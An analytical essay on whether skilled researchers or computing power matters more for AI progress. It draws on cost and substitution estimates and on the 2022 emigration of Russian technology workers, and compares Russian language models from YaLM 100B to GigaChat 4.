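In 2012 the equipment for a breakthrough in AI cost roughly $1,000. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, built a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting its parameters. Training it to recognise objects in photographs took five or six days on two Nvidia video-game graphics cards. In that year's ImageNet competition the network, AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

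Anyone could have bought the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet, so the scarce input was knowing what to do with them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 44-fold by 2019. With those methods, one of the 2012 cards could have done the job in about six hours. But researchers trained much larger models instead of using less compute. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, joined Google in 2013.

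### The growth of compute and capital

Epoch AI measures a data centre's computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The largest site equalled 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Between August 2024 and June 2026 the record doubled about every seven months on average. The chips alone in a site with 300,000 actual H100s would draw about 210 megawatts. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

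Epoch AI estimates that the computing power the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. A country that cannot buy new chips therefore has a smaller share of the world's compute every year, even if all its old machines still work. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so having data centres is not enough. A data centre that runs a shop's recommendations helps the country's researchers only if they can get time on it.

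Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. It has also signed contracts worth $630 billion for future computing capacity and equipment. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company must pay for 70% of this even if it goes unused. Few governments and hardly any universities could make such a commitment.

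### What companies spend on staff and on compute

Developers' spending on each input is one measure of how much it matters. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the cost, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time each person named on a research paper had spent on the model.

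In these percentages, a model's hardware cost is only the value the hardware lost during the model's development. By this method, the final training run of GPT-4 cost about $40 million, but buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. A developer can avoid the larger cost by renting the hardware.

Epoch AI has more recent figures for whole companies, drawn from press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The percentages below are shares of each company's total expenses.

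| Company and period | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving users | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% (with other costs) | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The fairest comparison with the older estimates leaves out compute used to serve users, because serving users does not improve the next model. On that basis, staff account for 25% of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax, 28% at Z.ai and at most 41% at Anthropic. These figures include sales and office staff, so the share for researchers must be lower. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue and operating loss imply total operating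 costs of about $17 billion, so compute was a little over half. The other $8 billion covered staff pay, including shares, and all other costs.

In most industries, people are the main expense of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labour at around 70% of ordinary research and development spending, based on American government data. It uses the figure to model technological progress in general.

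If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and companies can buy as much of each input as they like, an input's share of costs measures its effect on output. With staff at 25% of research costs, losing 10% of staff would reduce research output by 2.6%, while losing 10% of compute would reduce it by 7.6%. But an input can be indispensable even if it makes up a small share of costs, as pilots do at an airline.

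### What researchers said held them back

In June and July 2022 CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers what limited their work, and published the results as *The Main Resource is the Human*. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as their priority for extra funding, and as a limit on which projects they took on. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a later conference paper on the survey, where they put the number of participants at more than 500, all in the United States.

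The survey is good evidence about ordinary AI research in a country where anyone with money could buy chips. It's weaker evidence about the frontier, because the respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough of it, and more often gave it top priority in their budgets. Researchers also choose projects that suit their equipment, so someone with four graphics cards who studies small models may truthfully report that compute is no obstacle.

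The survey answers are also old, collected about four months or more before ChatGPT came out. In 2023 CSET still thought that the compute needs of the largest models were growing more slowly than before, but frontier companies have since multiplied their spending. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, said in 2026 that his team's compute cost far more than its employees, R&D World reports. Nvidia sells the chips, and a high cost does not prove a shortage, but few academics in 2022 would have said that they spent far more on compute than on staff.

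Most academics in the survey did not think compute would be a major reason for them to move to industry. This is some evidence against shortages of compute driving researchers away, at least when they are mild.

### Two estimates of how easily talent replaces compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, from companies' behaviour. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company will want more compute for each employee, and σ determines how much more:

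*change in ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × change in ln(wage ÷ price of compute)*

They applied this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and compute per employee rose by even more than the change in relative prices. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute. This would make talent and compute good substitutes.

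Their alternative model counts experiments instead of computation. An experiment on a small model may be a poor guide to a large one, so researchers at the frontier need experiments that grow with the models they are building:

*near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ compute used to train a frontier model*

Here x is the saving from working at a smaller scale. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000.

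The two models give opposite answers because computation became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of computation halves while frontier models grow tenfold, each near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. The companies in the data kept paying for these experiments instead of hiring more people, as buyers do when they have no alternative. In the model based on near-frontier experiments, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would mean that talent and compute are almost perfect complements.

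How much a country short of chips loses when researchers leave depends on σ. Suppose it has only a tenth of the compute that its researchers could use. If σ is close to zero and the researchers are equally good, nine-tenths of them could leave before output fell. If σ is 2.58, output would fall if even a few left.

The near-frontier model also implies that researchers can become less valuable to their country even if none of them leave. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a country whose stock of chips stays the same can run only about a seventeenth as many near-frontier experiments after two years.

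Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Epoch AI found that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs in 2024, which makes the one-third assumption look doubtful, although the categories may not match exactly.

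The data behind the 2.58 figure are somewhat better, but that model fails a simple check. If it were right, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely. Both models also assume that all employees are equally good, so neither could show the effect of losing a few exceptional people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still says only that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour.

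Each approach plausibly suits a different aim. Teams that build small models can experiment cheaply at the scale they care about, so careful design can save them a lot of compute. Teams that build frontier models eventually have to test their ideas at a scale few can afford.

### Better methods and larger scale

Researchers mainly contribute better methods, so the value of talent depends on how much those methods achieve without huge amounts of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that gain had been available to everyone, a talented team with modest equipment would have benefited as much as Google.

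Gundlach and colleagues found that a small team would have gained far less. They trained small language models and replaced recent improvements with older techniques, one at a time, to measure how much compute each improvement had saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding other studies' estimates for the improvements they did not test brought the total for small models to less than 100-fold.

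Most of the remaining gain appeared only at larger scale. The most important advance was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same result, and in somewhat larger ones it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023 and estimate that even an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale. This estimate is uncertain because the largest transformer in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

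Researchers without compute may also be unable to tell which ideas are good. An eightfold advantage is hard to miss even in a small experiment, but some improvements show up only in large training runs. Around 2020, developers followed a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, and a better rule came out in 2022. The two rules give nearly the same efficiency in small runs, so even a brilliant researcher with a few chips would have had little chance of noticing that the earlier one was worse.

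*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives more credit than Gundlach and colleagues do to improvements that work at any scale, though it agrees that the transformer is not one of them. They disagree partly because Gundlach and colleagues counted only arithmetic. One of the paper's examples, FlashAttention, saves time and energy by making better use of a chip's memory, but it does not reduce the arithmetic. A country with a fixed number of chips gains if a training run finishes in half the time, so Gundlach and colleagues' results probably understate how much good engineers can help it.

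In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of compute, progress shared across the field and each developer's own methods. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Over the period, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used to train the best models rose about 5,000-fold.

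Developers' own methods mattered much more for smaller models. The most efficient developer, Microsoft, got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. The compute needed to reach a modest score also fell 50-fold among the major developers. Some of Microsoft's advantage probably came from other companies' compute, since it trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by stronger models. Even so, these results are the best evidence that a country can build competent models with skilled people and few chips.

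The 80% to 90% attributed to compute for frontier models probably understates what people contributed. The companies with the most compute also employed many of the best researchers, and making thousands of chips work together takes skilled engineers. Comparing finished models attributes much of their work to compute. Epoch AI adds that much of the measured progress in software may come from better training data, which people have to collect, filter and test. People who know a country's language and institutions might do that work better than a foreign company.

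Some ideas still save a great deal of compute at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance as much as about ten times more training compute would have, although each answer costs more to produce. However, OpenAI already had a lot of compute when it released the first such model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that many of the most notable innovations came from compute-rich companies, and concludes that talent, copying and training on rivals' outputs together probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute. The record is not enough to determine how much of these companies' advantage comes from the compute itself and how much from the people it attracted.

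### Pay as a measure of a researcher's value

In July 2025 Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years, or about $62 million a year. A company that spends $40 billion a year on compute, Anthropic's rate in late 2026, would recover that annual pay if one researcher made its compute 0.16% more productive. At a university with $1 million worth of compute, the same improvement would be worth about $1,600.

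If talent and compute are complements, very high offers to researchers are to be expected. These offers reflect what a researcher is worth to a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the same person may be worth far less to a country without such chips.

Competition between companies can also push a researcher's pay above her value to the country where the companies compete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would create $20 million of new value at either of two companies and help whichever one hired her take $50 million of business from the other. Each company gains $70 million if it hires her and loses $50 million if its rival does, so each would pay up to $120 million. If both companies are American, the United States gains only $20 million. If one of them is in another country, her employer's country also gains the $50 million, and the other country loses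 it.

Pay can also understate a researcher's value, because publishing ideas and training students benefit people who do not pay her.

Pay for junior researchers is more useful to a government, because there are many more of them. According to Epoch AI, a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American figure is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Closing the full dollar gap for 100 researchers would cost $15 million to $25 million a year, which is less than Anthropic now spends on compute in six hours. A government could find that much quite easily, but giving them enough chips for frontier work would cost far more.

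### Unpublished know-how

A paper usually describes the method that worked. The researchers also know which ideas failed, which settings they tried, how they mixed the training data and what went wrong when they moved to more chips. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with an older method of adjusting the parameters unless they used small batches. Another team found settings that made the same method work almost as well as the modern one. That team published its settings, but a company that finds something similar often keeps it secret, and a rival may have to hire someone who worked on it.

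Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They ranked companies by their centrality in this network, giving more weight to hires from well-connected companies. A company that became more central by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the next year, even after accounting for how many AI workers it had. This fits the idea that new hires bring know-how with them, but investors and job-seekers may both have been drawn to companies that were already doing well. The study also identified AI jobs by keywords, so most of these workers were probably not working on frontier AI.

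Know-how also spreads without anyone changing jobs. In 2020 Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing the system within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI suggests that just learning something is possible can lead rivals to put more effort into it.

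Knowledge of specific methods goes out of date quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates and finds that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. At that pace, if an engineer leaves a company knowing methods four times as efficient as everyone else's, the rest of the field will catch up in 12 to 16 months. Teams with little compute may take longer if many of the gains appear only at large scale.

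An engineer's judgement lasts longer than their knowledge of the latest models. Someone who has seen a dozen large training runs fail will probably recognise the signs in the next one, even if the model is new, and can teach colleagues to do the same. But a country with few chips may have no large training runs where the engineer can use that judgement, and their knowledge of the frontier will become more out of date with each new model that companies elsewhere train.

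## The departure of Russian technology workers in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within weeks tens of thousands of Russian technology workers had left the country. Most built business software, websites or banking systems, and probably only a small minority worked on AI. But AI developers worked for many of the same employers and had the same reasons to leave, and the data on software workers as a whole are much better.

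### Two waves

In late March the Russian Association for Electronic Communications, an industry body, told members of parliament that 50,000 to 70,000 information technology (IT) specialists had already left. It expected up to 100,000 more to leave in April, according to The Moscow Times' *170K Russian IT Specialists Could Emigrate by April* (2022). Departures slowed instead, and Al Jazeera's *‘Criminal adventure’: Ukraine war fuels Russia’s brain drain* reported that air fares had risen steeply and that a few people were returning because Russia had not imposed the martial law they had feared.

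On 21 September President Vladimir Putin announced the call-up of 300,000 men, and a larger wave of departures followed. The Bell's *Russia’s IT exodus and the Kremlin’s futile efforts to reverse it* quotes a source close to the digital ministry who put the spring wave at 35,000 IT workers and the autumn wave at 70,000 to 80,000. Men and women left in roughly equal numbers in spring, but men outnumbered women two to one in autumn, as one would expect if people were leaving to avoid the army.

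Software workers could leave much more easily than the physicists of 1992, who needed a foreign employer and usually a visa. A programmer could fly to Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan or Turkey without a visa and keep the same job. *Внешняя миграция российских IT-специалистов* (Балабанова and Лазенкова, 2026) examines why IT specialists emigrated, using an early 2024 survey of 316 specialists, just over half of whom lived abroad. About a third of the emigrants kept their old job by working remotely, and another 22% moved to a foreign branch of the same company. Almost half chose their destination partly because they could enter without a visa.

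In the survey, 82% of respondents named fears for their safety as a reason for leaving, and 79% named political disagreement. About half mentioned worse working conditions, such as blocked websites and bank cards. Low pay, the main complaint of Russian scientists in 2000, had little to do with these departures, and only 14% mentioned a good job offer abroad.

### What the estimates count

The best-known figure comes from the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev. He told parliament on 20 December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, or up to 10% of the workforce, were abroad and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies, according to Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Minister* (2022) also quotes him as saying that many others had already returned. The 100,000 therefore includes only people still abroad that December, and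 the number who left during the year must have been higher.

If the minister was right about both figures, Russian employers had lost only about 20,000 people, or 2% of the workforce. That loss probably grew. In the survey by Балабанова and Лазенкова, 66% of the emigrants had worked for Russian companies before they moved, but only 30% still did by early 2024. The share may have fallen less among emigrants as a whole, because the survey recruited from Telegram groups about relocation, which presumably attract people who want a foreign job.

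The Bell's figures for the two waves add up to between 105,000 and 115,000. This is close to the minister's total but only weakly confirms it, because both figures probably come from the same ministry. The industry body's estimate for spring alone is higher than The Bell's, perhaps because it included people who soon went home.

Emigrants' impressions produce much larger numbers. Survey respondents who had stayed in Russia said that, on average, 25% of the IT specialists they knew had left, while those who had left said 46%. People tend to know colleagues like themselves, so neither figure is a good estimate for the country, but the gap shows how strongly the choice of respondents affects the result.

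The total number of Russian emigrants gives another rough check on the minister's figure. According to Mironenko's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?*, The Bell calculated in 2024 that at least 650,000 people had left since the invasion and not returned, and 43% of the emigrants in a large academic survey worked in technology. Multiplying the two gives about 280,000 technology workers, almost three times the minister's figure. This is surely too high, since the 650,000 include children and others without jobs, and technology workers may have been more willing to answer an online survey.

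At the low end, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia's IT Industry Loses Personnel and Control* (2025) puts the loss at just over 20,000 IT specialists in three years. It is odd that a country at war with Russia gives a lower figure than the Russian government does, and the agency does not explain its method. The minister's 100,000 is still a reasonable estimate of how many were abroad at the end of 2022, though nobody outside the ministry can check it.

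### Tracing developers on GitHub

The best independent evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and work on it together. Wachs (2022), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, started from a list of developers whose profiles placed them in eastern Europe in February 2021, a year before the invasion. Each had made at least 100 public code contributions in 2019 and 2020. He looked up the same profiles on 22 June and 8 November 2022 and compared 15,543 developers from Russia with 19,808 from ten other countries in the region, including Poland, Estonia and Serbia.

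| Change since February 2021 | Russia, June | Russia, November | Comparison countries, June | Comparison countries, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed a new country | 7.4% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Removed or obscured location | 11.3% | 13.2% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Deleted profile | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Press reports from the time give 13.2% for both of the first two rows in November. The 13.2% for a new country was preliminary, and Wachs later published the lower figure in the table.

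In *Measuring Russian Brain Drain in Real Time* (2023), Wachs treats 11% as a lower bound for the share who emigrated and about 25% as an upper bound. The upper bound would mean that nearly everyone who hid their location had left. Some developers would have moved even in peacetime, so subtracting the comparison countries' rate leaves 8.3% of Russian developers who listed a new country because of the war or something else specific to Russia. Doing the same for all three rows gives about 20%.

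This difference-in-differences comparison could mislead if the war also affected developers in countries such as Poland or Estonia, and Wachs warns that the war may have made them less willing to move. He also could not tell how many of the Russians had left between February 2021 and the invasion. The rise between June and November offers some reassurance, because Russian developers were still changing country much faster than the others.

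GitHub does not verify the locations users list. A freelance programmer in Moscow might hide the city, or claim to live elsewhere, to avoid losing foreign clients, which would make emigration look larger than it was. But people who fled the call-up had only seven weeks to settle somewhere and update their profiles before Wachs checked them, so he probably missed many of these emigrants.

His 11.1% and the minister's 10% describe different groups, so one does not confirm the other. Active open-source programmers often know people abroad and can show foreign employers their work. Someone who maintains accounting software for a factory in the Urals has fewer such advantages and was probably less likely to leave.

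Developers arriving from Russia and Belarus increased the number of active GitHub developers in Georgia by 94%, in Cyprus by 60% and in Armenia by 42%. These percentages are large partly because the countries had so few developers to begin with. Georgia had 180 and gained 169. The United States received the most Russian developers (206), but they would have been a tiny addition to its software industry.

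Russia's neighbours later lost some of the emigrants they had gained. By 2024, according to Mironenko, 58% of the Russian emigrants surveyed in Georgia and 47% of those in Armenia had moved on, often to a third country such as Serbia. Very few of those in western countries were leaving.

### The more experienced went

The developers who left had been more active than those who stayed, averaging 418 code contributions over the two years before 2021, against 301. The medians, 204 and 171, were closer, so a minority of very active emigrants accounts for much of the difference. The 11.1% who listed a new country had made 14.0% of the contributions. This selection was milder than among the Soviet mathematicians who emigrated. But contributions are a crude measure of talent, because correcting a spelling mistake can count as much as fixing a serious bug.

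The emigrants stood out more for their collaborations, averaging 3.6 collaborators each in Russia, compared with 1.4 for those who stayed. They also accounted for a fifth of Russian developers' collaborations with people in other countries. When Wachs removed them from the network of collaborators, it broke into more separate pieces than when he removed the same number of people at random. Some connections would have survived the emigration, since two programmers can keep working on shared code from different countries.

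The emigrants also tended to be more senior. Among the employees that Балабанова and Лазенкова surveyed, 57% of the emigrants held senior positions, compared with 29% of those who had stayed, and 3% were juniors, compared with 13%. The emigrants were slightly older, with a median age of 31 against 28, whereas Soviet scientists who emigrated in the 1990s had been younger than their colleagues. A junior programmer in 2022 had less to offer a foreign employer and was less likely to have a job that could continue from abroad.

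The headcount understates the loss because experienced workers were hard to replace. Ivan Begtin, who runs a Russian open-data non-profit, said in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* that employers could quickly replace thousands of juniors, but that losing experienced people did serious damage. By the autumn of 2022, recruiters had plenty of juniors but were already short of mid-level and senior developers.

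Other countries did not gain everything that Russia lost. In the survey, 15% of emigrants said their work had become less complex over the previous two years, compared with 5% of those who stayed. One project manager who had moved to Israel said his new job was similar to the one he had held 13 years earlier. Those who stayed were more likely than emigrants to say that their work had become harder and their workload had grown, probably because they were covering for absent colleagues.

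### AI researchers

None of these figures separates AI researchers from other software workers. The counts of academics give some idea of how many researchers left, but they do not separate AI researchers from biologists or historians.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The great Russian brain drain* (2023) compared old and new staff lists and identified at least 270 academics, 75 of them foreigners, who had left both Russia and their jobs at leading universities in Moscow and St Petersburg. The Higher School of Economics (HSE) lost 160 and Skoltech, a small technical university near Moscow, lost 32. Both do AI research, but HSE also has large departments of economics and social science, so these numbers alone are weak evidence of how many AI researchers left. The count excluded anyone who had moved abroad but kept a Russian post.

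A second investigation, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024), used ORCID, an online register where researchers list their jobs. Among Russian researchers who changed employer, the share moving abroad rose to 30% in 2022, after a decade at about 10%. The register showed more than 600 departures. Allowing for people who are slow to update their entries raises the estimate to about 1,600, and including those who deleted or ended a Russian job without listing a new one adds another 900.

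Publication records suggest a slower loss. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) cites an estimate by Lovakov that Russia was losing a net of about 0.8% of its active researchers a year, in nearly every field. A sudden exodus takes years to appear in this kind of data, because a scientist who emigrated in late 2022 might not publish from a new address until 2024. Even so, academics clearly left at a much lower rate than the developers on GitHub, since universities hire slowly and few professors could move their laboratories abroad.

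AI researchers probably fell somewhere in between. Those at internet companies did work much like that of the programmers Wachs studied, and foreign employers wanted their skills immediately. University researchers faced the same slow hiring as other academics unless they were willing to go into industry.

Counting Russian papers at AI conferences could give a misleading estimate of how many researchers emigrated, as it would in physics. *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (Science|Business, 2023) reports that Russian authors presented nearly 6,000 papers in one British physics conference series in 2021, 1,023 in 2022 and only 106 in part of 2023. Most of the Russian physicists had stopped taking part in these conferences but were still working in Russia.

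### Exemptions, cheap mortgages and threats

The Russian government responded in March 2022, when Putin signed a bill giving the technology sector relief from income tax and its workers exemptions from army service, Al Jazeera reported. The military exemptions addressed the fear that drove many people out, and they seem to have had some effect. In the 2024 survey, 36% of the specialists who had stayed named a deferment or an exemption from mobilisation among their reasons, while 72% named family in Russia. Even with the exemptions, many workers left in September 2022.

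The most expensive measure was probably the subsidised mortgage, also introduced in 2022. Employees of approved companies could borrow at 5% if they earned at least 100,000 roubles a month, or 150,000 in cities of more than a million people, and the state paid the rest of the interest. More than 100,000 people have used the scheme, according to The Moscow Times' *Айтишников оставят без льготной ипотеки из-за отсутствия денег в бюджете* (2026). The subsidies will cost 77.8 billion roubles in 2026, which is up to 780,000 roubles per borrower, or nearly eight months' pay at the lowest qualifying salary.

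A mortgage gives a programmer a reason to stay for years, unlike the one-time Soros grants. In the survey, 20% of those still in Russia said debts such as mortgages held them back from leaving. But many borrowers would surely have stayed anyway and bought a cheaper flat. A regression discontinuity study at the salary threshold could measure the effect, as long as employers didn't raise salaries so that staff qualified.

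In 2024 the government raised the rate to 6%, lowered the maximum loan and excluded Moscow and St Petersburg. These changes saved money, but Wachs had found that developers from those two cities were the most likely to emigrate. By October 2026 officials were discussing whether to end the scheme because the war had left little money in the budget.

The state also considered punishing people who worked from abroad. Putin's party, United Russia, prepared a bill to bar Russians who paid taxes in other countries from some kinds of work. Parliament discussed higher income taxes for those who stayed abroad and free flights home for those who returned. Some companies banned remote work from abroad on their own initiative. Shadayev argued against strict limits because they would push people into foreign companies, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Says 100K IT Specialists Have Left Russia This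 Year* (2022). He had a good point, since a Moscow bank lost little if an engineer moved to Armenia and kept working for it, even though Russia lost tax revenue. Many emigrants later moved to foreign employers, though difficulty moving money out of Russia could also explain that.

### How many came back

In April 2024 the digital ministry said that two-thirds of the technology workers who had left in 2022 had returned (The Moscow Times, *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says*, 2024). That would be about 66,000 people and would leave only 3% or 4% of the technology workforce abroad.

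Independent evidence points to far fewer returns. OutRush, a project run by researchers at western universities, surveyed about 8,500 emigrants and found that 8% went back to Russia between the summer of 2023 and 2024. Balabanova and Lazenkova also cite an estimate from RANEPA, a Russian state academy with no obvious reason to understate returns, that 10% of all emigrants went back. Other estimates in the press range from 15% to 45%.

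The ministry and OutRush could both be right if most of the 66,000 returned before the summer of 2023, because OutRush measured returns only among people who were still abroad then. Shadayev spoke of "quite significant" returns in June 2023. But OutRush may have lost touch with some people who went home and no longer wanted to answer questions from abroad, which would make its figure too low. The ministry's figure of two-thirds still looks too high. If between 10% and 45% of the minister's 100,000 returned, 55,000 to 90,000 stayed away, or roughly 5% to 9% of the workforce.

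Those who returned were probably less sought after by employers, on average, than those who stayed abroad. A third of the returnees in the OutRush survey said they could not find good jobs abroad, a problem the most sought-after engineers would seldom have had. The share of emigrants who returned may therefore overstate how much of the lost talent Russia recovered.

Money is unlikely to bring many of the others home. When Balabanova and Lazenkova asked specialists what might make them return, 70% named a change in Russia's politics, 49% the end of the war, and only 17% guarantees of safety or exemption from the army. Eighteen percent had no plans to return.

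Claims of a mass return have continued without better evidence. The Moscow Times' *В Госдуме заявили, что 70% уехавших из России после войны вернулись обратно* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Oleg Matveychev, a member of parliament, said without giving data that 70% of all emigrants were back. A month earlier, ABC News' *Russians are still fleeing abroad, citing fears of a new mobilization* (2026) reported that people worried about another call-up and internet restrictions were leaving, though in far smaller numbers than in 2022. One of them, a 28-year-old digital marketing worker, had already left in 2022 and come back.

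## Russian AI after the departures

In June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian search company Yandex published the weights of YaLM 100B, a language model with 100 billion parameters. It was larger than any similar open model that businesses were free to use, according to The Hindu's *Russia's Yandex opens public access to AI large language model*. The model page, *YaLM 100B*, states that Yandex trained it for 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 chips. Yandex almost certainly bought those chips before the invasion.

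YaLM is therefore better evidence of what Russia could do before the departures than after them. Russian developers were competent followers, already well behind the leaders when the emigration began. OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years before YaLM, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about as much text.

### From YaLM to GigaChat 4

Since then the state-controlled bank Sber has published the largest Russian models. It presented the latest, GigaChat 4, on 26 November 2026. The model has 708 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), as Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, explains. Total size therefore makes a poor comparison with YaLM, which used all its parameters every time. Training compute is a better one, and a common approximation is:

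*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text*

| Model | Published | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Compute (YaLM = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM 100B (Yandex) | June 2022 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite (Yandex) | 2025 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 4 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Sber) | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | about 11 trillion | 10 |
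| GigaChat 4 (Sber) | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | about 20 trillion | 27 |

The token counts for the two Yandex models come from Analytics India Magazine and systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)*. Yandex has not published the size of its larger recent model, YandexGPT 5 Pro, so the table may understate what the company can do.

The training compute of Russia's largest open models grew 27-fold in under four and a half years, but it would have grown about 500-fold at the 4.1-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about four times the figure for GigaChat 4.

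GigaChat 4 is nevertheless much better at programming than GPT-4 was, because Sber could use methods that others had published in the meantime. Some of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including the technique that lets GigaChat 4 handle very long texts. Sber's developers say they trained the previous generation from scratch, without foreign weights (salute-developers, *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*). Some other Russian developers took the cheaper route of adapting a foreign model. T-lite, a small model from the Russian bank T-Bank, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to a table on Sber's *GigaChat* page. YandexGPT 5 Lite works with software written for Llama because it shares Llama's layout, but that does not show it was built from Llama's weights.

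### How far behind

In June 2025, Clark (2025), who co-founded Sber's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 417* that Sber's open models scored well below Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. He found the closed models' scores suspiciously high, because the largest scored 87% on a programming test where an open model scored 38%. The open models were very small (they used 3 billion parameters per token), which explains part of the gap, but he was right that nobody outside Sber could check the closed ones. He thought the results on MERA, a Russian-language benchmark, more believable. The largest GigaChat model came sixth there, behind models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google.

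Sber has since published the weights of its largest models, so anyone with enough chips can repeat its tests. On the 15 tests listed in the model card *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, that model averaged 60.1, compared with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek had released seven months earlier. The Russian model was ahead on MERA and far behind on a test of completing tasks through a computer's command line (13% against 29%).

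GigaChat 4 scored 71% on that kind of test, compared with 62% for a recent DeepSeek model and 78% for France's Mistral Large 4. The DeepSeek model was probably the lighter Flash version, which is the 4.1 model Sber names in the press material behind Псковское агентство информации's *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GigaChat 4 scored 24%, compared with DeepSeek's 43%.

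Comparisons with American models suggest a gap of a year or more. GigaChat 4 solved 80.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, matching the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, GigaChat 4 scored close to what OpenAI's GPT-5 scored without tools in August 2025.

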